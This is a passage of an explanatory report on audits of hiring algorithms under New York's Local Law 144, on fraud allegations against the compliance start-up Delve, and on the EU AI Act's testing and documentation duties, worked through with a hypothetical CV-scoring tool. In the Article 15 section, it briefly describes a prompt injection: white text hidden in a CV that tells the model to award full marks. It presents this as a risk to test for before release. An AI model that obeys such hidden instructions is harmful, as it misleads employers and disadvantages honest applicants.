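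The second assumption still leaves open which of the unknown applicants were selected. If the group makes up 40% of the known applicants, it would account for 20 of the 50 unknown ones. The ratio could then be as low as 0.67 (40 ÷ 120, divided by 0.5) or as high as 1.0. Of the two percentages, 28% is the more realistic. Both show how often a reader cannot rely on a ratio that looks acceptable, not how many tools discriminate.

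The employer could narrow the range with almost no extra work by publishing how many of the unknown applicants were selected. It already knows this number, but the rule does not require it to publish it. If the employer in the example reported that the tool selected 20 of the 50, the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.53 to 0.62, and the highest would fall from 1.20 to 1.0. The ratio would be lowest if all 30 rejected applicants belonged to the group and none of the 20 selected ones did.

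South Wales Police also lacked demographic data when it checked its facial recognition for bias. New York's audits at least show how many people were left out of the calculation.

### What publication made possible

Outsiders found these weaknesses because the law made employers publish figures and explain where the data came from. Gerchick and colleagues also released their data and code, so other researchers can compare tools, auditors and years, or recalculate the ranges with different assumptions.

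The work took the researchers hundreds of hours because the city has no central register and employers post their audits in different places and formats. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so the earlier figures were available only to people who had saved a copy. The researchers found 25 reports for 2023 but could find 2024 successors for only 13 of them. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool, and others may have ignored the duty to repeat the audit.

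Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to submit each audit to a public register in a standard, machine-readable format and to keep old audits available. They also recommend requiring a version number for the tool. These changes would make the documents easier to check, but a register would not solve null compliance unless employers also had to declare when they use a tool they consider outside the law.

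### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

DCWP later reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, which it identified from the researchers' lists by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, then checked DCWP's work for the period from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025.

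DCWP had found one problem among the 32 companies. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group. DCI carries out such audits, including about a fifth of those in the Gerchick study, so it has a commercial interest in how strictly the city enforces the law.

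The 17 are potential violations, and several may concern the same company, so they do not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The difference between one and 17 still casts serious doubt on DCWP's review. The department did not use its formal workbook for such investigations, and it did not consult the city's technology office when deciding whether a company had broken the rules. The 32 companies were the ones that had published something, so neither review could show how many others should have.

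DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those other companies. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's complaint line, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even a working line might have produced few complaints, because DCWP asks people to name the tool and explain the suspected violation, which is difficult for applicants if the employer never disclosed that it was using a tool.

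DCWP replied that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited, and that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Few complaints and one detected problem are weak support for that view, since most test calls were misrouted and the department's review missed many problems. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, route complaints properly, check whether employers repeat their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations.

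A demonstration could reveal details that a published summary cannot, such as the employer's cut-off score and whether recruiters ever overrule the software. But the department declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified, saying only that it might look at some of them.

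### Changes in 2026

The city's political leadership has since become more interested in enforcement. Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner early in 2026. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division at DCWP. The firm expects scrutiny of algorithmic decision-making and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

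The bias audits themselves show less sign of change. In August 2026, the city's web page on the law, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still offered the 2023 rule and guidance, with no announcement of an amendment or penalty. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in 2025, and the Comptroller described enforcement as rare. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. That study could provide evidence missing from the published ratios.

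A more immediate problem may come from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination. It plans to rescind its guidelines containing the four-fifths rule, the usual benchmark for interpreting impact ratios. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review noted that the EEOC's timetable projected final action in November 2026, and that the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. New York's auditors could still calculate impact ratios because the formula is in the city's own rule, but the benchmark would lose the EEOC's support.

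The federal categories that auditors use to compare groups are also at risk. Local Law 144 does not list the groups itself, but refers to the race and sex categories that employers must report to the federal government on a form called the EEO-1. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing that reporting requirement. If it abolishes the requirement, the city may have to amend its law to specify which groups an audit must cover.

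## The Delve allegations: security certificates said to come from a template

Some employers in New York posted bias audits with identical results and no explanation. In March 2026 an anonymous writer described the same pattern in hundreds of draft security audits and alleged that the cause was fraud.

The drafts belonged to customers of Delve, an American start-up whose software helps companies obtain security reports and certificates. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) puts Delve's valuation at $300 million. The anonymous writer, DeepDelver, claims in *Delve* to work for a former customer and alleges that Delve drafted the auditors' conclusions and that audit firms signed them without checking. Delve denies the allegations, and Corporate Compliance Insights stressed that they remain unproven.

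### SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for SOC 2 reports. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. A company hires a licensed accounting firm to examine its controls, meaning the measures with which it protects customers' data, and large customers often ask for the resulting report before they buy. A SOC 2 report is not a certification, as a podcast from the Journal of Accountancy points out. It contains an accountant's opinion and the tests behind it, in up to five sections:

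1. the auditor's opinion;
2. a signed statement in which the company's management vouches for its description of the system;
3. that description, which the company provides;
4. a list of the company's controls, with the auditor's tests and results for each;
5. any other information the company wants to add.

For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls are suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, which was three months for the Delve customers that DeepDelver describes. Suppose a company promises to close the accounts of departing employees within a day. A Type I auditor can read the procedure and check that it exists. A Type II auditor picks a sample of people who left during the period and compares the date each person left with the date the company closed their account.

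To certify an organisation under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, a certification body audits its procedures for finding and treating security risks. The certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in between. ISO 42001 applies the same approach to AI. It requires an organisation to assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks and effects, and keep reviewing how it manages them.

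Young AI companies often need these documents to win large customers, who will send them confidential data. According to DeepDelver, Delve's sales staff cited AI companies such as Lovable, Bland and Wispr Flow as customers. Delve also offered help with ISO 42001, but DeepDelver reports that Delve's platform did not support the standard and that outside consultants did the work by hand. DeepDelver sorts the leaked files into SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 forms, so the leak provides no evidence about ISO 42001 certificates.

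### Why the auditor must be independent

People who judge evidence they prepared themselves are unlikely to notice what they left out, and they have a reason to overlook what they know is weak. The AICPA's standards therefore require the auditor to be independent of the company and forbid the auditor to take on management's responsibilities. The auditor has to design the tests, evaluate the evidence and reach the conclusions itself.

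The company that sells compliance software also has an interest in the result. It wants its customers to pass quickly, yet it collects the evidence and may recommend the auditor. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* tells accountants to look closely at their contracts with software companies whose customers they also examine. *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*, published in the same journal a few weeks before the allegations, warned that accountants' independence comes into question if they accept unrealistic deadlines or if the company referring the work promises clients favourable outcomes.

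DeepDelver alleges that Delve told customers none of its clients had ever failed an audit. An audit firm that gets most of its work from one software company has an obvious reason not to fail any of that company's clients.

### What DeepDelver alleges

According to DeepDelver, hundreds of Delve's customers learned by email in late December 2025 that a publicly accessible spreadsheet linked to their draft audit reports. Delve's chief executive wrote to customers that human error had exposed the spreadsheet and that their audit reports were still valid. DeepDelver and people at other customers then analysed the files.

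They counted 575 files, of which 81 were ISO 27001 forms and 494 were SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II. They also collected customers' trust pages, the public web pages where companies list their security measures.

| Pattern | How often DeepDelver found it | Who is responsible for the content |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence about security software "with the feature of scanning the device automatically" | 493 of 494 SOC 2 drafts | The client |
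| The same four controls "could not be tested" | 259 of 259 Type II drafts | The auditor |
| The same list of 51 controls | 321 of 322 trust pages that listed only SOC 2 | The client |

The four untested controls concerned responding to security incidents, announcing changes to key staff, insuring against cyberattacks and deleting the data of customers who leave. Auditors may legitimately write that they could not test a control because the event that triggers it never happened. But in these drafts the explanation was the same every time, down to a missing "were" in "because there no security incidents reported". The explanation does not make sense for insurance, because an auditor can read an insurance policy whether or not anyone has attacked the company.

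In some drafts, the client had not yet supplied the company description, network diagram or signature, but the auditor's opinion, tests and results were already there. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) lists a related allegation that some conclusions existed before the observation period had ended. If that is true, those conclusions cannot have been honest Type II findings, because nobody can report how a control worked over three months until the three months are over.

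DeepDelver also describes their own employer's experience. Becoming "compliant" took about four hours plus two hours per employee, while doing the work properly later took more than 200 hours. Staff uploaded screenshots of their laptop settings once, yet the standard Type II text recorded that the auditor had seen evidence of daily checks for security updates. The company also adopted ready-made minutes for a board meeting that never took place.

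This account is first-hand, but its writer, DeepDelver, is anonymous and has a grievance against Delve. It also reflects badly on the customer, which DeepDelver says knew that Delve's standard policies were inaccurate but adopted them anyway because nobody had time to rewrite them.

### What identical wording can and cannot prove

The sentence about scanning devices is weak evidence of wrongdoing. It appears in the description of the system, which is the client's responsibility, and companies often start such descriptions from a template. Hundreds of companies could also have security software that scans their devices. The odd phrasing does show that the descriptions have a common source, because 493 independent writers would not all have chosen it. Someone has to look at a company's laptops to find out whether the sentence is true of that company. DeepDelver says that their employer had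 never installed such software.

The untested controls are much stronger evidence, because the results are the auditor's responsibility and the facts should differ between companies. All 259 drafts record that the company lost no customers during the period. If the companies are independent of one another,

chance that none of the 259 lost a customer = (chance that one company lost none)²⁵⁹.

Even if each company had a 95% chance of keeping every customer, the chance that all 259 did so would be about 1 in 590,000. If each had a 99% chance, the figure would be about 7%, but few businesses are that likely to keep every customer, and the drafts make similar statements about staff changes and security incidents. Almost certainly, nobody checked this text against each company's records before it went into the drafts.

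That still does not prove fraud, because a draft can contain placeholder results that the auditor replaces after testing. This would be dangerous because a hurried auditor might leave a placeholder in, but the final report could still be correct. The comparison between drafts and signed reports is therefore crucial. DeepDelver shows this comparison for two companies, finds no difference in the text apart from the auditor's digital signature, and asserts that the same is true of the others.

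Identical final reports would not prove that an auditor skipped the testing, because it could test every control and then use stock wording for each clean result. The proof would be in the auditor's working papers, which should record the samples it chose and the evidence it saw. Copied text also does not show that any particular customer was insecure, because a company may have good security that its report describes badly.

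Two exceptions help narrow down the problem. One company replaced the standard description with a detailed account of its own system, but DeepDelver found that the auditor's tests were still the same as everyone else's and did not cover many of the measures described. It seems unlikely that an auditor who had designed tests for that company would have ended up with these. The other exception, Lovable, used a different audit firm. Its report combined Delve's standard description with tests and conclusions that seemed specific to Lovable, so a template for the client's part need not prevent a real audit.

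Another draft had one audit firm's name on the cover and a different firm's licence number beneath the opinion. This could be a clerical error, but it suggests that whoever assembled the draft could change the auditor without changing the contents. Searching for copied sentences may not catch the next case, because a language model can reword each report in seconds.

### Delve's reply

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*, which Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* dates to 20 March, states that the company neither conducts audits nor issues reports. Delve says that licensed auditors do both and that customers may choose their own auditor. It considers overlap between reports normal because many clients adopt the same controls, based on common standards. It also says that auditors supply the report templates, and that customers must review and finalise its ready-made policies, forms and board minutes,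 which it calls "starting points only".

This is a reasonable explanation for the similar descriptions and lists of controls, but not for the test results. Delve says that the customer receives a draft report to edit and that the auditors then test the controls, so results already in the draft cannot have come from that testing. If the auditors supplied a template with the results filled in, which would be consistent with Delve's reply, they would bear more of the blame, but the results would still have come before the tests.

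Template board minutes are harder to defend than template policies, because a company can adopt a ready-made policy and then follow it, whereas minutes record a meeting that has already happened. The form that DeepDelver reproduces has a generic agenda, with blanks for action items and the date of the next meeting. A customer that held a meeting could use the form honestly, but one that invented a meeting date made a false statement itself, although DeepDelver alleges that Delve's staff recommended accepting the standard text.

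Delve later offered customers a free second audit by an independent firm and a free penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Its chief executive then conceded in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards and halting any automation that interacted with audit workflows. The chief executive also called the posts a smear campaign built on fabricated claims and data taken out of context, and alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences to steal data.

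These steps are not an admission that any report was false, and a company might take them simply to calm its customers. But Delve first defended its auditors as established, accredited firms, then later found that some did not meet its standards. The alleged theft is relevant to the writer's motives and methods but has little bearing on whether the documents are genuine, and Delve itself described the leaked file as its audit tracking spreadsheet.

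The second audits could provide better evidence than either side has offered. If Delve or the new auditors published how many customers lacked controls that their first reports had listed as working, outsiders could judge how serious the problem was. That figure would probably be too low, because some customers may have fixed the gaps before the second audit.

Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. One of Delve's founders described this as "parting ways", according to The Tech. The removal is a business decision and does not establish whether the reports are true. The Tech's April 2026 account contains accusations and denials, but no finding by a court or regulator.

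### The accountants' response

The AICPA has since made this kind of auditing easier to catch, though without naming Delve. Accounting firms undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect a selection of their work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a May 2026 alert to reviewers. Under the alert, if a firm gives different clients identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures because it did not respond to each client's risks, its work is "nonconforming", meaning that it fails professional standards in important respects.

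The alert also warns that reading one file is often not enough. A reviewer who suspects a problem may select several reports, often about five, from different partners and compare them with one another and with the previous year's reports. This is the right check for the pattern DeepDelver describes, because a single copied report can look normal. A firm that fails the review may have to change its quality procedures or have an outsider review its completed work.

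Delve's defence that overlap is normal is therefore only partly consistent with the profession's rules. Clients may share many controls, but the auditor has to adapt the tests to each client. The AICPA did not apply that principle to Delve's auditors in the alert, and would need their working papers to do so.

Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* points out that a new firm can sell reports for some time before anyone reviews its work. It also cites a notice about allegations involving a compliance vendor, in which the AICPA promised to act with respect to its members if the auditors turned out to have broken professional standards, lacked a licence or stayed outside peer review. The notice does not say that any of this happened.

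### The malware in LiteLLM

LiteLLM, a Delve customer, makes software that lets developers use many language models through one interface. In spring 2026 it had a malware incident. Simplify's *Delve Technologies* reports that LiteLLM then decided to get new certification through a Delve competitor and to find its own independent auditor.

*Sued, Breached, and Betrayed*, a blog post by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, links the malware to a data breach at the AI company Mercor. It treats the breach and the allegations against Delve as a single scandal and attributes LiteLLM's SOC 2 and ISO 27001 documents to Delve. Little evidence besides the timing supports that connection. To blame the malware on a false report, an investigator would have to show that LiteLLM lacked a control the report recorded as working, and that this control would have stopped the attack. Captain Compliance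 also sells in the same market as Delve, which gives it a commercial reason to make the connection.

A genuine report would not have ruled out the malware either. Suppose a software company publishes 200 updates during the period of a Type II audit, and one of them skips the required security review. An auditor who samples 20 updates at random has a 90% chance of missing it. The sample also excludes any update published after the period ends. Topflight Apps notes that a Type II report covers only its observation window, so a report on three months contains no tests from the other nine months of the year.

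An honest audit might still have helped LiteLLM. For example, if it had found that too many people could publish updates, the company could have restricted access and made an attack harder. That is a reason to want a real audit, but it does not imply that a certified company should never distribute malware.

A buyer worried about a false report can check the auditor's licence, ask the auditor whether it did the work, and request underlying evidence such as penetration test results. DeepDelver writes that many of their company's large customers never looked at its report, while others asked for evidence the company did not have, and it lost several of those sales.

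The usual mistake people make with a true report is to assume that it covers more than it does, and they can often avoid this by reading it carefully. According to DeepDelver, the management statements in the Type II reports from Delve's usual auditor listed security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy as covered, but the tests covered only security. A reader could have noticed the mismatch by comparing the two sections.

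A SOC 2 report can be accurate about how a chatbot company protects its customers' messages and still include no test of what the chatbot tells them. A genuine ISO 42001 certificate is more relevant to the chatbot's safety, because the auditor has examined how the organisation manages the risks of its AI. But a buyer still needs test results for the particular model to know how often it gives a wrong or dangerous answer.

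## What the EU AI Act requires on paper and in testing

Delve's customers wanted security reports because large buyers asked for them. The EU's AI Act will legally require providers of AI systems that it classes as high-risk to document and test them. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, is a marked-up text of the Act as amended.

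Suppose a company called Norda, with 60 employees, sells a program that reads CVs, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and shows recruiters the highest scorers. Norda built the program on another company's language model. Its first customers are a supermarket chain and a public hospital. Norda is the provider, and each customer is a deployer.

| Duty | What Norda writes | What Norda tests or builds |
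|---|---|---|
| Classification (Article 6) | An assessment, if it claims an exemption | Nothing |
| Risk management (9) | The risks, the measures against them and the test thresholds | Tests before release |
| Data (10) | Where the data came from and how it prepared them | Checks for bias and gaps |
| Technical documentation (11) | The file for the authorities | Nothing new, but the file must include the test reports |
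| Logs (12) | Nothing | Automatic recording of events |
| Instructions for use (13) | The manual for deployers | Nothing new, but the accuracy figures come from the tests |
| Human oversight (14) | A description of the measures | Controls that people can use |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15) | The declared accuracy | Tests and technical protection |
| Quality management (17) | Policies and procedures | The tests that the procedures prescribe |
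| Conformity assessment, declaration and CE mark (43, 47, 48) | A signed declaration | Nothing beyond the earlier tests |

### Classification

Annex III of the Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, and National Law Review notes that employment is among them. A provider can still claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk and does one of four limited jobs: a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has already finished, detecting patterns in past decisions, or preparing for an assessment. A program that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify. However, an Annex III system is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics. Norda's program does this, so it does not qualify for the exemption.

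A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasons before selling the system, register the system in an EU database and give the reasons to an authority on request. Nobody outside the company has to approve the claim. The Omnibus kept the registration but removed from it the short summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is on sale. Visitors to the database can still see which exemption a provider relies on, but no longer why. This is still more disclosure than in New York, where an employer that considers its hiring tool outside the law publishes nothing.

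### Risk management and the choice of threshold

Under Article 9, Norda must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in both normal use and foreseeable misuse. For example, the program might score people with career breaks too low, and a busy recruiter might reject everyone below 60 without reading their CVs. Norda must reduce such risks through design where it can, then through other controls, and through information and training for its customers. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", and Norda makes that judgement.

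The company must also test the program before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". This is stricter than the American standard for DNA software, which did not require laboratories to state an acceptable level of error. But the AI Act lets the provider choose the metric and threshold, and that choice can decide the result. Suppose experienced recruiters pick 1,000 qualified applicants from old applications, and Norda counts how many of them its program would shortlist.

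| Qualified applicants | Number | Shortlisted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a career break | 900 | 828 | 92% |
| With a career break | 100 | 73 | 73% |
| All | 1,000 | 901 | 90.1% |

The program passes if Norda chose a threshold of 90% for all qualified applicants. It fails if Norda chose 85% for each group. Chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall, since the margin of error for a group of 100 is about nine percentage points either way. Norda could not ignore the gap, because women take more career breaks than men, and Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate measures against them. But the Act does not list the groups to compare, so a provider that never thinks of career breaks will not find this gap.

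To check for ethnic bias, Norda would need data that EU law treats as especially sensitive. The Act allows a provider to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Among other conditions, the provider must show that other data would not be enough and delete the sensitive data once the bias is corrected. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers, so the hospital could check how the program treats its own applicants, though the permission does not require it to.

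### What the authorities read and what the employer reads

Norda must finish the technical documentation before it sells the program, keep it up to date and hold it for the authorities for ten years. Annex IV sets the minimum content, which includes:

- the version of the system, its intended purpose and the main design choices, with the reasons for them;
- the data, the testing methods, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed;
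- the program's accuracy, including for particular groups of people;
- the risk management system, later changes and the plan for monitoring the program after release.

A signed test report gives an investigator a specific result to check, which someone has vouched for and another tester can try to reproduce. PIP's design file was complete too, but testers can test Norda's program again without access to Norda's premises.

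The instructions for use, which go to the customers, must state the program's accuracy and known circumstances that could reduce it or create risks, but they need to give its performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". The 73% figure therefore belongs in the file that the authorities can read, but Norda could argue that the supermarket does not need it. The argument would be weak, since Norda knows about the gap and must disclose foreseeable risks to fundamental rights. Still, the recruiters, who could compensate for the gap by reading those CVs themselves, don't see the file.

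As a small company, Norda may submit the file on a simplified form, which the Commission has not yet designed. The Omnibus extended that option to somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps. The form must still cover the elements in Annex IV, so its value to an inspector will depend on how much detail companies must provide.

Norda also has to describe a language model that another company trained. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing what information and technical access the model's developer will provide. South Wales Police had no such access when NEC kept the details of its training data confidential. The Omnibus made breaches of the Article 25 duty punishable by fines.

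### Human oversight, accuracy and quality management

Article 14 requires Norda to design the program so that people can oversee it effectively. Recruiters must be able to understand the program's limits, stay alert to the tendency to rely too much on computers, and overrule or stop the program. Norda can build in some oversight measures and leave others to its customers, who must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

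An override button would satisfy a superficial reading of this article, but recruiters whose screens show only the top 50 applicants will rarely notice a qualified person in 300th place. Article 9 requires tests of compliance with all the technical requirements, including oversight, so Norda should test the recruiter and the program together. It could give recruiters 200 applications, including 20 from qualified people whom the program has scored too low, and count how many of those 20 scores they override. If they override only four, the oversight is ineffective even though the button works. Checking that the button exists would not reveal this means-ends decoupling.

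Article 15 calls for an "appropriate level" of accuracy and resilience against manipulation, but sets no figure. It directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. For example, an applicant might try to manipulate the language model by hiding an instruction in white text on a CV, telling it to award full marks. Norda has to try such tricks before release to find out whether they work, because it can't learn that from a written promise of security.

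The quality management system sets out this work in written procedures. Article 17 lists 13 subjects they must cover, including which tests to carry out before, during and after development and how often to repeat them. Small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises may follow parts of this article in a simplified way, an option that the Act originally gave only to the smallest firms.

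### Internal control and notified bodies

Norda can assess the program itself, because Article 43 assigns internal control to every category in Annex III except biometrics. The procedure takes up only a few lines in Annex VI:

1. Norda verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. It examines its technical documentation to assess whether the program meets the requirements.
3. It verifies that its development process and its monitoring after release match the documentation.

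None of these steps requires Norda to run the program. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) describes a conformity assessment more broadly, as a framework that combines technical and non-technical assessments with documentation duties. This reading makes sense because nobody can honestly conclude that a program is accurate from a file without test results. The third step also directly checks for policy-practice decoupling. But the company checks itself, and may repeat the mistake it made when it wrote the file.

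Norda then signs a declaration of conformity, for which it takes sole responsibility, adds a digital CE mark and registers the program in the EU database. A system that an outside notified body has examined carries much the same mark, followed by an identification number.

Annex VII describes the examination by a notified body.

| | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
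| Who examines the procedures and the file | The provider | The notified body |
| Further tests | Not part of the procedure | The notified body may demand them, and carries out its own, as appropriate, if the provider's tests do not satisfy it |
| Access to data | The provider already has it | Full access to training and test data where relevant |
| Access to the trained model | The provider already has it | Only if other reasonable means have failed |
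| After approval | The provider's own monitoring | Periodic audits, with extra tests if the notified body wants them |
| Certificate | None | Valid for up to four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in products |

Annex VII gives a notified body more freedom to test than TÜV Rheinland's auditors used at PIP. But it does not mention unannounced visits, which the EU added to its medical device rules after the PIP scandal.

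The route depends on the type of system:

- **Most of Annex III**, including employment, education, credit scoring and policing, takes internal control.
- **Biometric systems**, such as facial recognition, may take either route if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards. Without such standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, they need a notified body. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public authority takes the notified body's place.
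- **AI in products such as medical devices and lifts** follows the procedure in the law on that product, with the AI Act's requirements added to the examination.
- **AI in cars, aircraft and, since the Omnibus, machinery** falls almost entirely under the laws for those sectors, into which the EU is to write corresponding AI requirements.

AI in a product is high-risk only if the law covering that product already requires an outside assessment. Those laws were written for other hazards, such as crushing or electric shock. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues argue that classifying AI by these laws does not adequately consider the risks specific to AI. They also question whether various borrowed procedures are suitable for assessing AI. All four work for Germany's accreditation body, which judges the competence of assessors. Their criticism concerns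 products, so it does not show that internal control is wrong for a program like Norda's.

### Harmonised standards

The Act's requirements are general, and technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to it, authorities presume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity").

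Suppose a future standard on accuracy tells providers of hiring software to report error rates by sex and age. If Norda follows it, its hiring program is presumed to meet the Act's accuracy requirements, and an authority that doubts this has to produce evidence against the presumption. The presumption would not cover cybersecurity if the standard leaves that out, and it does not prove that the program is safe. Norda may also choose not to follow the standard, but it must then describe in detail how it met the requirements by other means.

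A good standard could remove much of Norda's freedom to choose a flattering threshold. A vague one, like the DNA software standard, would give legal protection to weak tests. Companies that help write a standard also help decide what they will legally have to do. Jacobs and colleagues cite an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in 2025 into how the Commission keeps the adoption of AI standards transparent, inclusive and accountable.

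The standards are late, and in July 2026 the European Union gave this as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties, along with delays in setting up national authorities. If the standards don't arrive, the Commission can adopt common specifications that carry the same presumption. Until a standard or specification exists, a provider of facial recognition must go to a notified body, whereas Norda can assess itself in either case.

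### Duties after release

Article 72 requires Norda to collect and review evidence of how the program performs in use, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission was going to impose a template for the plan, but under the Omnibus it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. This gives providers more freedom to design useful monitoring, but also lets them plan very little.

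Norda will have trouble detecting its program's worst errors, which are low scores for qualified applicants. If the hospital receives 1,000 applications and reads only the 100 with the highest scores, it won't learn whether any of the other 900 applicants were qualified. It could estimate the number by reading a random 90 of those applications. If nine of the 90 applicants are qualified, the program has probably missed about 90 people in all. A plan that counts only customer complaints would also miss these errors, since applicants rarely know why an employer rejected them.

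Deployers must also monitor the program, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that they are using it. If the hospital has reason to think that the program presents a risk even when used according to the instructions, it must stop using the program and inform Norda and the authority.

Article 73 also requires Norda to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days. These include deaths, serious damage to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the program could count. After reporting an incident, Norda must investigate it, and must tell the authorities before altering the program in a way that could hide the cause.

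A system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Adding a feature that scores video interviews would probably qualify. Replacing the language model with a newer version is less clear, because Norda cannot know whether the change affects compliance until it repeats its tests. Under internal control, Norda alone decides whether a change requires a new assessment. A provider with a certificate must tell its notified body about such changes, and the notified body decides. If the supermarket substantially modifies the program, it becomes the provider and takes over Norda's duties.

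Public authorities have much stronger powers than Norda's customers. Under Article 74 and the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, they can:

- obtain the documentation and, where necessary for their work, the data that Norda used for training and testing;
- inspect premises without notice;
- acquire the product under a cover identity and test it;
- demand the source code, if they need it to assess conformity and if tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents have proved insufficient.

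An inspector could therefore pose as an employer, submit pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break, and compare the scores. This would be a better check for discrimination than reading the source code, because it is hard to tell from the code how a language model will treat a particular CV. National bodies that enforce equality law can request Norda's documents through the authority and, if those are not enough, ask the authority to organise a test.

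### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 separately requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The hospital has to do this assessment for Norda's program, but the supermarket does not, even though it may reject far more applicants.

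The hospital must describe how, when and how often it will use the program, which groups of people the program could affect, and what specific harm they could suffer. It must also explain who will oversee the program and what the hospital will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then sends a completed questionnaire to the market surveillance authority. Article 27 requires this documentation, but it does not require the hospital to test the program on its own applicants.

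The assessment overlaps with a DPIA, which the hospital will probably need as well. A DPIA must also examine whether processing the personal data is necessary and proportionate, which Article 27 does not require. The market surveillance authority receives the results of every fundamental rights assessment, apart from exceptional exemptions, whereas the data protection authority normally sees a DPIA only on request or when a high risk remains. Serban and colleagues point out that a provider that decides how to process personal data may need both a DPIA and a conformity assessment.

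The Omnibus lets deployers refer to their DPIA, or copy the relevant parts, instead of writing the same thing twice. This is sensible if the DPIA is good, but many of the DPIAs the EDPS read were weak on risks to people's rights, and referring to or copying one of those would repeat the weakness in a second document. Both assessments also draw on the provider's instructions for use, so if Norda leaves the 73% figure out of its instructions, the hospital will probably leave it out of both.

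### The timetable and the other changes

Before the Omnibus, most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products a year later. The current dates are below.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product laws already protect people well enough to replace particular AI Act requirements |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for Annex III systems, including Norda's |
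| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. If Norda sells the first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to supermarkets for years without a conformity assessment. A version intended for public hospitals would have to comply by August 2030. The exemption spares companies from reassessing old products, but it also gives Norda a reason to launch early and put off a redesign, even one that would make the program fairer.

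The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer AI features in products will count as high-risk. It softened the duty to train staff, which now requires supporting the development of their knowledge about AI rather than ensuring a sufficient level of it. It gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A national authority will still supervise Norda's program because its model comes from another company. The Omnibus did tighten some rules, most visibly by banning AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent.

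### Does self-assessment invite paperwork?

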